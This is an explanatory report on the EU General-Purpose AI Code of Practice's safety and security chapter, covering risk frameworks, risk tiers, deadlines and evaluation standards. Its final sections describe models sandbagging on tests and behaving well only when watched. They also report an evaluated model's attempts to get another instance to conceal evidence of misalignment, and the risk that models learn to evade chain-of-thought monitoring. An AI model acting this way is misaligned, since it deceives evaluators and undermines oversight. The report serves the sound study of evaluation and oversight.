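# External Model Evaluation and Documentation Duties in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

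## What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that sets out how companies developing large AI models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts developed it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a press release issued on 10 July, the day the Code was published. One of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security ("the Chapter"), concerns only the developers of the most capable models. A company that signs the Chapter, a "Signatory", agrees to document how it manages the gravest risks, test each model, have independent outsiders test it too unless an exemption applies, and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

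The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Every commitment a Signatory makes under the Code is a way of meeting a duty the Act already imposes.

### Which models fall under the rules

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many different products. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models that meet these criteria do not qualify, and some that miss them do. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much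 computation its training took. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

Providers have extra duties for a subset of general-purpose AI models, those with systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

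This definition is relative to "the most advanced models", which change every few months, so the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, the provider may argue in that notification that its model does not belong in the class. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so waiting for the answer before starting work is risky. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed,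 and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The Chapter shortens "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to "model". From here on the word has that meaning unless the context shows otherwise.

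### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, and most of it concerns documents. The provider must keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also prepare a second set for "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do, and offer it without waiting for a request. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Releasing a model as open source can remove the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

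Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of those models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text:

- Under point (a), the provider evaluates the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document that testing.
- Under point (b), it assesses and mitigates systemic risks at Union level, including their sources.
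- Under point (c), it tracks and documents serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate.
- Under point (d), it ensures adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure behind it.

Point (a) does not specify who runs the evaluation, how much time they get or which version of the model they test. Only point (c) requires the provider to report anything to the AI Office, and it covers incidents, not test results.

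The Act addresses who should do the testing most directly in its preamble. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, calls for the necessary model evaluations, in particular before a model first goes on the market, and for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The word "or" allows a provider to do all its testing in-house, and "as appropriate" gives it further latitude. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties of their own. The Act alone therefore does not clearly oblige anyone to bring in outside evaluators.

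The recital refers to internal or external testing, but the Code calls for both. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Chapter, Signatories ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model in addition to the internal evaluations, unless one of two exemptions applies. The Chapter also has Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model (the "Model Report"), with documentation that a provider would otherwise hold until someone requested it.

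### Article 56 and the standing of the Code

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice. The AI Office started the drafting in July 2024 and appointed the thirteen experts. More than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states took part over three rounds of consultation. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the Code, reports over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

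Two of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, cover the obligations in Article 53 and are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Transparency chapter contains a standard Model Documentation Form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories complete the form before release, keep it for at least ten years, and normally answer downstream companies' requests within 14 days. The third chapter, Safety and Security, covers the obligations in Article 55. Providers can sign chapters separately, but they lose the benefit of the Code for any chapter they don't sign. xAI, for example, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

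Under Article 55(2), signing a code of practice carries less legal weight than complying with a European harmonised standard, which standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. A code creates no such presumption. Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

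*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance, while "recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore, in principle, find a Signatory in breach of Article 55 even if the Signatory had followed the entire Chapter.

Signing the Code has practical value. The Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 confirming that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. The AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, has also endorsed the Code. In its guidance on signing, the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for Signatories on whether they follow the Code.

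Providers that do not sign the Code must report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the Code. These providers may also face more requests for information and for access so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations.

That suggestion complicates the Commission's position that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. The position is formally correct, since nobody has to sign the Code and a Signatory can withdraw at any time. But a provider that refuses to sign and also uses no external evaluators will presumably have to justify that absence as one of the main gaps in its gap analysis. External evaluation is the rule for Signatories, with exceptions, and the Commission is likely to use it as the benchmark for other providers' alternatives, so it is neither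 strictly mandatory nor entirely optional.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office offered to collaborate with Signatories and promised to treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line. In late 2026, a company can therefore be selling a new model that is fully subject to enforcement alongside an older one whose deadline is still months away.

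### The Chapter's ten Commitments

The Chapter has ten Commitments, divided into numbered Measures, and four appendices that contain much of the technical detail. The last column marks the Commitments that most directly concern evaluation and documentation.

| No. | Commitment | What the Signatory does | Central here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Writes, follows and updates its own rules for managing systemic risk (the "Framework") | Yes |
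| 2 | Systemic risk identification | Works out which systemic risks the model could pose | |
| 3 | Systemic risk analysis | Evaluates the model, estimates each risk, monitors after release | Yes |
| 4 | Systemic risk acceptance determination | Sets criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether to proceed | Yes |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Puts safeguards in and around the model | |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protects the model from theft and unauthorised access | |
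| 7 | Safety and Security Model Reports | Reports on the model to the AI Office | Yes |
| 8 | Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Assigns responsibility and resources inside the company | Yes |
| 9 | Serious incident reporting | Tracks and reports serious incidents | |
| 10 | Additional documentation and transparency | Keeps further records and publishes summaries where necessary | Yes |

Commitment 2 is not marked, but it determines which risks the evaluations cover, because Signatories analyse each risk they identify under it. These always include the four that Appendix 1.4 calls the specified systemic risks, whatever else the provider finds.

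The first risk is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers to building such a weapon. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

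For these four risks, the Signatory must also define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Beyond the four, the provider lists other possible risks from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and decides which are systemic for its model. The examples it has to draw on include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. Whether it runs full evaluations for any of these depends on its own analysis.

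### Evidence about the provider and evidence about the model

A provider can produce two different kinds of evidence to show that it meets these Commitments, neither of which is named in the Chapter's glossary. A compliance attestation is a statement, by the provider or an outsider, that the provider's conduct meets stated criteria. A capability measurement is evidence from tests of the model itself, regardless of the provider's procedures.

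Under Measure 1.3, a Signatory assesses whether it has kept to its own Framework at least every twelve months after placing a model on the market, and it records any lapses and the reasons for them. An assessment that finds no lapses is a compliance attestation. Model evaluations under Measure 3.2 can produce capability measurements. For example, evaluators might give a model a set of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws and count how many it completes.

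Suppose a company commits in its Framework to run cyber tests every time training compute doubles. A reviewer checks the logs and accurately attests that every test ran on schedule and that the right executive signed off the results. But the testers used the version that customers get, which scored low because it refuses most requests to attack a system. The same model with its safeguards removed might complete most of the tasks.

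Samwald and colleagues call this failure "under-elicitation", and they also want evaluators to guard against models that detect a test and deliberately underperform. A review of conduct will catch either problem only if its criteria cover test quality and the reviewer is competent to judge it.

A reassuring test result also does not establish that a company manages risk well. If an outside laboratory with full access finds that a model cannot do the tasks, that is good evidence about one version of the model on one date. It does not show whether the company protects the model from theft, whether anyone there has the authority to stop a release, or whether the tests will happen again next month when the model gets new tools.

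A test score has no pass mark until someone sets one. Under Commitment 4, the Signatory does this by defining and justifying risk tiers in its own Framework. Whether a score is acceptable also depends on the safeguards and the safety margin, so a high score may be acceptable if the safeguards are strong enough, and a modest one may be unacceptable if the margin is thin. The provider therefore judges even a flawless external measurement against criteria it set itself.

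## Writing and reviewing the Safety and Security Framework

One Framework covers all of a Signatory's models, and the company must have it in place before releasing the first. The Code requires the Framework to be "state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice, meaning the methods that providers of such models already accept as best. On that reading, a company that copied its competitors' policies would fall short.

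Companies can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the viewpoint of an invented developer. METR, an organisation that tests the most capable models, drew it mainly from the Chapter and warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. Many companies also have older voluntary policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. These policies commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards.

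### What goes into the Framework

Measure 1.1 lists the Framework's contents, starting with trigger points for lighter evaluations, such as automated tests. A Signatory runs these throughout a model's life, between full risk assessments, and they do not have to meet the Chapter's quality standards for full evaluations. In the Framework, the Signatory sets when they happen and justifies the choice. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider user access, more computing power per answer, or a new "affordance", such as a connection to outside tools. The choice matters because a company that tests only when training compute grows will miss a model that becomes more dangerous when it gets a web browser.

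Under Measure 1.2, the company combines the results of these lighter tests with its monitoring after release and with reports of serious incidents. If this evidence looks worrying, it widens or deepens the assessment, or runs the full process again. In the full process, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the full process at least once before release, though it can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

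The core of the Framework is its measurable, capability-based risk tiers. Measure 4.1 allows the provider to add other metrics to a tier's definition, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. There must be at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a provider whose model reaches the top tier has to define a new one above it.

For each tier, the Framework describes in general terms the safeguards the provider would need once a model reaches that tier. For each risk with tiers, it also includes the provider's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The provider can draw on surveys or on forecasts it makes jointly with other providers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Security upgrades and safeguards against misuse can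 take months to build, so a provider that expects to reach a new tier soon has a reason to start building them now.

The Framework also describes "whether and, if so, by what process" outside actors, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model. The word "whether" means that a company can comply by writing that nobody outside has any influence. (The Chapter deals with the findings of independent external evaluators separately.)

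The company then explains who is responsible for what. Measure 8.1 describes one arrangement that is sufficient if it suits the risks. A board-level committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. Finally, the company explains how it will update the Framework and how it decides that an update is final.

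### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Whether the company may release a model depends on more than the tier it reaches. Under Measure 4.1, the Framework must describe how the company uses tiers to make this decision, and justify why using them that way ensures that the risks are acceptable. This applies to each risk separately and to the overall risk. A model that falls just below the limit for acceptable risk on each of cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation could still pose an unacceptable combined risk.

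The Chapter does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe or a maximum number of deaths. The provider chooses its own level of acceptable risk and must defend it as "appropriate" if the AI Office objects.

The provider must also include a safety margin that accounts for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may have been wrong, for instance because of weak elicitation (the technical work of getting a model to show its full capabilities in a test). People may also bypass the safeguards or switch them off.

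Suppose a company tests its models, without safeguards, on 200 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. Its top cyber tier starts at 50% of tasks completed. In the past, outside testers have raised its models' scores by about ten percentage points with better prompts and tools, and the company expects upgrades to add another five before the next assessment. It therefore subtracts a margin of 15 points and treats the tier as starting at 35%. A new model scores 38%, so the company applies the top tier's safeguards. The Chapter requires a margin but gives no formula for its size. With a margin of one point, the company would have released the same model with weaker safeguards.

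Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. "Using" includes use by the company's own staff, so the requirement applies even if the company keeps the model in-house.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it has to act before going further. It can withhold the model or restrict access to it, and it may have to withdraw or recall a model already on the market. It also adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company makes the decision at every stage and does not need permission from the AI Office.

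### The deadlines in a worked case

The company must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model.

Suppose a hypothetical company that has no Framework yet notifies the Commission on Monday 3 May 2027 and plans to release its model on Monday 7 June. Four weeks after notification is 31 May, and two weeks before release is 24 May. The company must confirm its Framework by the earlier of these dates, 24 May.

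Under Measure 1.4, the provider must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it. If the provider confirms it on 24 May, and business days run from Monday to Friday, the AI Office must have access by 31 May, one week before the release.

Postponing the release would give the company very little extra time. If the launch slips to 5 July, the two-week deadline moves to 21 June, but the company must still confirm by 31 May, because the notification date determines the deadline whenever the release is more than six weeks later.

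A Framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require, so the AI Office receives a finished document. The Office can object, but in this case it has a week to read the Framework before the model goes on the market.

### The Framework assessment

The invented company must complete its first yearly assessment under Measure 1.3 by 7 June 2028, twelve months after release. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined, or will soon seriously undermine, the Framework or the company's adherence to it.

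One such ground is an upcoming change to how the company develops models, if the change could make their risks unacceptable. Another is a safeguard that has stopped working well. Serious incidents and near misses also count if they suggest that the risks are unacceptable, whether they involve the company's own models or "similar models". The glossary defines similar models broadly enough to include a competitor's, so an accident at one company can bring forward the assessment at another.

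The company assesses the Framework's adequacy by considering whether its processes are appropriate for the risks, given how the company develops, releases and uses its models now and expects to over the next twelve months. It also assesses adherence, meaning whether it did what the Framework required. It records its lapses and sets out the measures it needs to take to keep to the Framework in future. Where it sees a risk of further lapses, it writes a plan to fix them.

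The provider answers both questions itself. Measure 1.3 does not require outside participation, although Measure 8.1 separately calls for internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance about risk management. The result does not automatically go to the AI Office. Measure 1.4 covers the Framework and its updates, so the provider can keep an assessment that leads to no update internal unless the AI Office asks for it.

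A review by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an idea of what self-assessment produces. The company has had a voluntary risk policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), since September 2023. In October 2024, well before the Code, Anthropic published four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's letter in the first year:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
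- It replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified with others, which it considered better.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.
- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for.

The list is candid, and its third item is a weakness in the evidence about the models. Anthropic concluded that all four models posed minimal risk. It also responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes testing worse. That may be right, but it shows that a failure to follow a rule can lead to a looser rule. Under the Chapter, Anthropic would have to justify the new interval as adequate, and it would again be the first to assess its own justification.

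### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

A Signatory's Framework can be hard to find because the company's best-known policy may not be the one that counts under the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The Framework itself is a separate document. When OpenAI published the summary in May 2026, it added that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

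Anthropic has also separated its legal compliance from its voluntary policy. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which it said would serve as its compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain voluntary. Anthropic did not name the EU Code in that statement, so it is unclear from the statement which document the AI Office receives.

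The FCF is much more likely to be Anthropic's Framework. In December, Anthropic described it as covering cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, the remaining one of the Code's four specified risks. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks, so the RSP could not serve as the Framework on its own.

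How do the two companies' public documents compare with the list in Measure 1.1?

Anthropic evaluates its models "at defined intervals" and every three to six months publishes Risk Reports, which assess the models' risks and explain its decisions to go ahead. The Code allows trigger points based on time, but Measure 1.1 would also require Anthropic to justify the interval, which is difficult when a model can gain new tools between reports.

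The FCF has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each risk domain. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared company policies with the Code in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and found these levels mostly qualitative. It found a more quantitative baseline only for the Critical level for AI research, and no clear mapping from OpenAI's levels to specific tests.

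OpenAI is stronger on mitigations for each tier. At High, it requires security controls and safeguards against both misuse and misalignment, and at Critical it can halt development. Anthropic also links the RSP's thresholds to security and deployment measures, and the FCF explains its approach to mitigations.

**Forecasts.** Anthropic's summaries of the FCF do not mention any estimate of when its models will reach the next tier. The dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with version 3.0 of the RSP, are for goals in the company's own safety work.

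Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of the company's board, to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust also receives regular briefings. This is a concrete process for getting outside opinion, though requesting a review is a weaker power than stopping a release.

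**Updates.** Anthropic publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with the date, the main changes and, for minor revisions, a marked-up copy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions issued between February and July 2026. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework in May 2026, when it called the framework the foundation of its approach. Neither pace is clearly better, because frequent revision keeps a policy current but makes it harder to hold a company to it.

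The Chapter lets companies publish summaries instead of full documents, and requires publication only where necessary. A forecast missing from a public document may therefore be in the unredacted copy at the AI Office.

### What a weaker pause commitment would mean under the Code

The most discussed revision to the RSP concerns Anthropic's commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It notes that version 3.0, from February 2026, substantially changed the policy. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this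 appropriate, even where the RSP does not require it.

Anthropic was free to make this change because the RSP is voluntary. If a Signatory made the same change to its Framework, Measure 1.3 would require a changelog explaining how and why, with a version number and date. The Signatory would also have to send the AI Office the new text within five business days of its confirmation and keep the Framework at least state-of-the-art. That last requirement is hard to reconcile with removing a safeguard because competitors lack it.

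None of this would forbid the revision. The obstacle is Measure 4.2, which allows a Signatory to proceed only if the risks are acceptable and makes no exception for a company that is falling behind its competitors. Even if a Signatory deleted every mention of pausing from its Framework, it would still be committed under the Code not to proceed with a model whose risks it had found unacceptable.

The company's remaining option would be to change what it counts as acceptable, arguing that its model adds little risk because a competitor already sells one that is just as dangerous. Withholding the second model may indeed prevent little harm. But Measure 4.1 requires the company to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk from its own model is acceptable, and a competitor's recklessness does not make the company's model safer. If the AI Office accepted this argument from one company, it would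 have to accept it from all of them, and each could use the others' models to justify its own.

### How tiers go wrong

The Future of Life Institute's complaint about OpenAI also applies to Google DeepMind. The Institute found that DeepMind's policy used qualitative thresholds for cyber and weapons risks, and only an exploratory one for manipulation. Companies have a good reason to write qualitative thresholds, because no test score directly measures what matters, which is whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A tier defined this way can still meet the Chapter's standard if the provider also states the test results at which it will treat the threshold as reached. Otherwise, two honest teams can place a model in different tiers based on the same scores.

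Even wording that seems quantitative can be vague. Version 3.0 of the RSP had a threshold for AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, which are very different. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

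That fixed the definition, but a clearly defined threshold can be just as hard to measure as a vague one. Anthropic's first policy set its safety buffer at a sixfold increase in scale. The company later admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions about such a buffer, so it relied on observation and rough estimates instead. In February 2026, Anthropic also had difficulty deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold. It concluded that the model had not, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model because it did not want to rely on those judgements alone.

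Two weeks after that, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The timing does not prove that it moved a threshold because a model was about to cross it, and the company had said openly that its old test was failing. In May it also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". Companies wrote many of these thresholds before anyone had seen the capabilities they covered, so some were bound to be wrong. But a provider would give much the same explanation for correcting a bad threshold as for escaping an inconvenient one.

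The Chapter does not prohibit either. It requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, which even gives a company a reason to redraw its tiers when a model reaches the top one. But the forecasts required by Measure 1.1 can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose a company predicts in 2027 that it will reach its top cyber tier in late 2028, then raises that tier's threshold in October 2028, a week after a test puts its newest model above the old one. The AI Office would have the forecast and both versions of the Framework, and it could ask the company to apply the old tier to the new results.

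## Running model evaluations to the Code's standard

A company tests a model to decide which risk tier it has reached, so the accuracy of that decision depends on the quality of the tests. Under Measure 3.2, a Signatory runs "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for every systemic risk it has identified, and Appendix 3 of the Chapter sets the quality standard. Because independent external evaluators have not signed the Code, the Signatory must ensure that their tests also meet this standard.

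### Lighter tests and full evaluations

The standard applies to the full risk assessment but not to the lighter tests at a Framework's trigger points. A lighter test might consist of 200 multiple-choice questions on virology that run automatically each time training compute doubles. For the full assessment, a company might remove the model's safeguards, ask it to plan laboratory work and have virologists mark the plans.

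Lighter tests need few resources, so a company can run them often. But if a crude test misses a jump in ability halfway through development, the company may not find out until the full assessment. By then, its own staff may have used the model for months.

Under Measure 3.2, companies can choose any evaluation method that suits the model and the risk. Examples from Samwald and colleagues include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave. In human uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Researchers can also build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a dangerous trait, and check whether a test detects that trait. Where the real material for weapons work is classified, evaluators can substitute harmless tasks that need similar skills.

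Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed test measures only the abilities its designers thought of. The company must also base its tests on what it has learned elsewhere, such as from incident databases or expert interviews. If criminals have used a competitor's model to find flaws in hospital software, the company has good reason to test its own model on such software.

An evaluation can measure a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances, or its effects on people. The difference between capabilities and propensities is especially important for loss of control. A model that could copy itself to another server but never tries poses a different risk from one that often tries and fails.

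The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Appendix 3.4 gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or in wide use
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

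The listed qualifications are only indications. Three virologists with PhDs would each have one, but their team would still fall short if none of them knew how to get good work out of a model. The team also needs adequate access, time and computing power.

### What makes a test sound

Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, defined all three in very similar words the year before the Code.

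A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the conditions of the test and does not come from a flaw in the method. Suppose evaluators write 400 new chemistry questions, keep them off the internet, shuffle the answer options, run the set ten times and read a sample of the model's answers. A high score then probably reflects knowledge of chemistry. If they download a popular question set and run it once, the answers may have been in the model's training data. Small choices in the method can also affect the score. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing the questions substantially changed the results, and another study in which ten runs of the same test gave noisy scores.

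An evaluation has external validity if its result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's safety testing of Llama 3 on this ground. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but did not account for users' ability to remove its safeguards cheaply with further training. The test may have been accurate for the model Meta released, but it was a poor guide to the model a criminal would use. A cyber test with better external validity would run a version without safeguards on a copy of a real company network, with staff watching for intruders. The evaluators would also record how the copy differs from the real network.

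A test is reproducible if another team can use the same data, code and settings and get a consistent result. For example, one team might measure 30% on a set of cyber tasks, and a second team using the first team's files might measure 31%. If an expert chats with a model for a week and reports that it seemed harmless but keeps no transcripts, nobody can repeat the test.

These qualities can conflict. Publishing a test makes it easy to reproduce, but also allows the questions to leak into training data, which ruins the test's internal validity. The Chapter therefore lets companies show reproducibility by securely releasing the materials to the AI Office. Open-ended testing is harder to reconcile with the reproducibility requirement, because no two experts will probe a model in the same way. Paskov and colleagues accept that reproducibility may not suit every type of evaluation, if evaluators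 carefully justify its absence. Appendix 3.1 contains no such exception, although Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing.

### How many tasks are enough

The invented company from earlier treats its top cyber tier as starting at 35% of tasks completed. Its next model completes 30 of 100 tasks, which seems to put it below the tier.

The standard error of that score is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, either side of the score, so it runs from 21% to 39%. The tier's starting point lies well inside that range. A model with a true success rate of exactly 35% would complete 30 tasks or fewer in about one test out of six.

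If the company uses 400 tasks and the model again completes 30%, the error is half as large, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The interval runs from 25.5% to 34.5%, so its upper end is just below the tier. A model with a true rate of 35% would score 30% or lower only about 2% of the time. Halving the error again would take 1,600 tasks.

Experts may need days to write and check a single realistic hacking task, so 400 may be too many for the company. It can instead widen its safety margin to allow for sampling error. The 15-point margin that lowered the tier from 50% to 35% covered only better elicitation and future upgrades. With only 100 tasks, the company would then have to treat any score above about 26% as reaching the tier. The Chapter names large enough samples and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference) among the ways to show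 internal validity, but sets no minimum for either.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and typical of the hacking the company worries about. If the 100 tasks are 20 variations on each of five software flaws, the model will tend to pass or fail whole groups together, and the true uncertainty is larger than 9 points. Running every task ten times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the tasks still cover only five flaws.

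### Getting the model to show what it can do

Adding tasks will not help if the test conditions keep the model from performing at its full ability. A model that could complete 60% of the tasks with good tools might complete 30% without them, and a 400-task test run without those tools would give a precise estimate of the lower rate.

Appendix 3.2 therefore requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators can give the model more computing time per answer, write better prompts or fine-tune it (train it further). They can also add tools and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in steps, run code and check the results.

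The Appendix sets two minimum benchmarks that a company must meet for this work. One is to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario. For an amateur working alone, ordinary prompts and public tools may be enough, but for an organised criminal group, evaluators would probably need custom scaffolding and fine-tuning.

The company writes these scenarios itself under Measure 2.2, so it can make the test easier by imagining a weaker attacker. The Chapter's security rules give some idea of a serious attacker, since they require companies to protect their models against groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. The elicitation rules do not refer to this definition, but if a company expects such a group to try to steal its model, it can hardly assume that the group would use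 the model unskillfully.

Evaluations must also reflect the model's expected use. Evaluators must match the tools and scaffolding of any product the company plans or is considering. They must also match how people already use similar models, if the company knows about that use and cannot exclude it for its own model. For example, a company might intend to sell its model as a writing assistant with no tools, while a competitor's customers run a similar model as a coding agent with internet access. If the company knows about that use and cannot rule it out, it has to test its model as a coding agent too.

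This benchmark matters most for loss of control, where there may be no attacker for evaluators to match. It can also be the harder one to meet in other areas, because a well-funded software company may build better scaffolding than any criminal.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. The Chapter's definition of deception includes cases where a model detects that evaluators are testing it and underperforms, which researchers call "sandbagging". If a model can complete 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails half of those, it scores 30%, the same as a model that can complete only 30%. Adding tasks makes the false score look more reliable.

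A model can also make a test of its tendencies misleading without underperforming. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, the company still doesn't know how it will behave with customers.

Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to minimise this risk. They can make tests resemble ordinary use, or fine-tune the model on similar tasks and check for a suspiciously large jump in its score. They can also read its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the raw chain of thought, and METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

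METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was so open. OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, which suggests that the monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR also credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, since penalising bad reasoning may teach a model to hide it. But METR warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

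An evaluation that finds no sign of sandbagging may therefore have missed it. METR argues that ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether a model is sandbagging, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A Signatory that reports no sign of sandbagging would have stronger evidence if it also showed that its methods catch a model organism, in this case a model deliberately trained to sandbag.

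### Testing the safeguards

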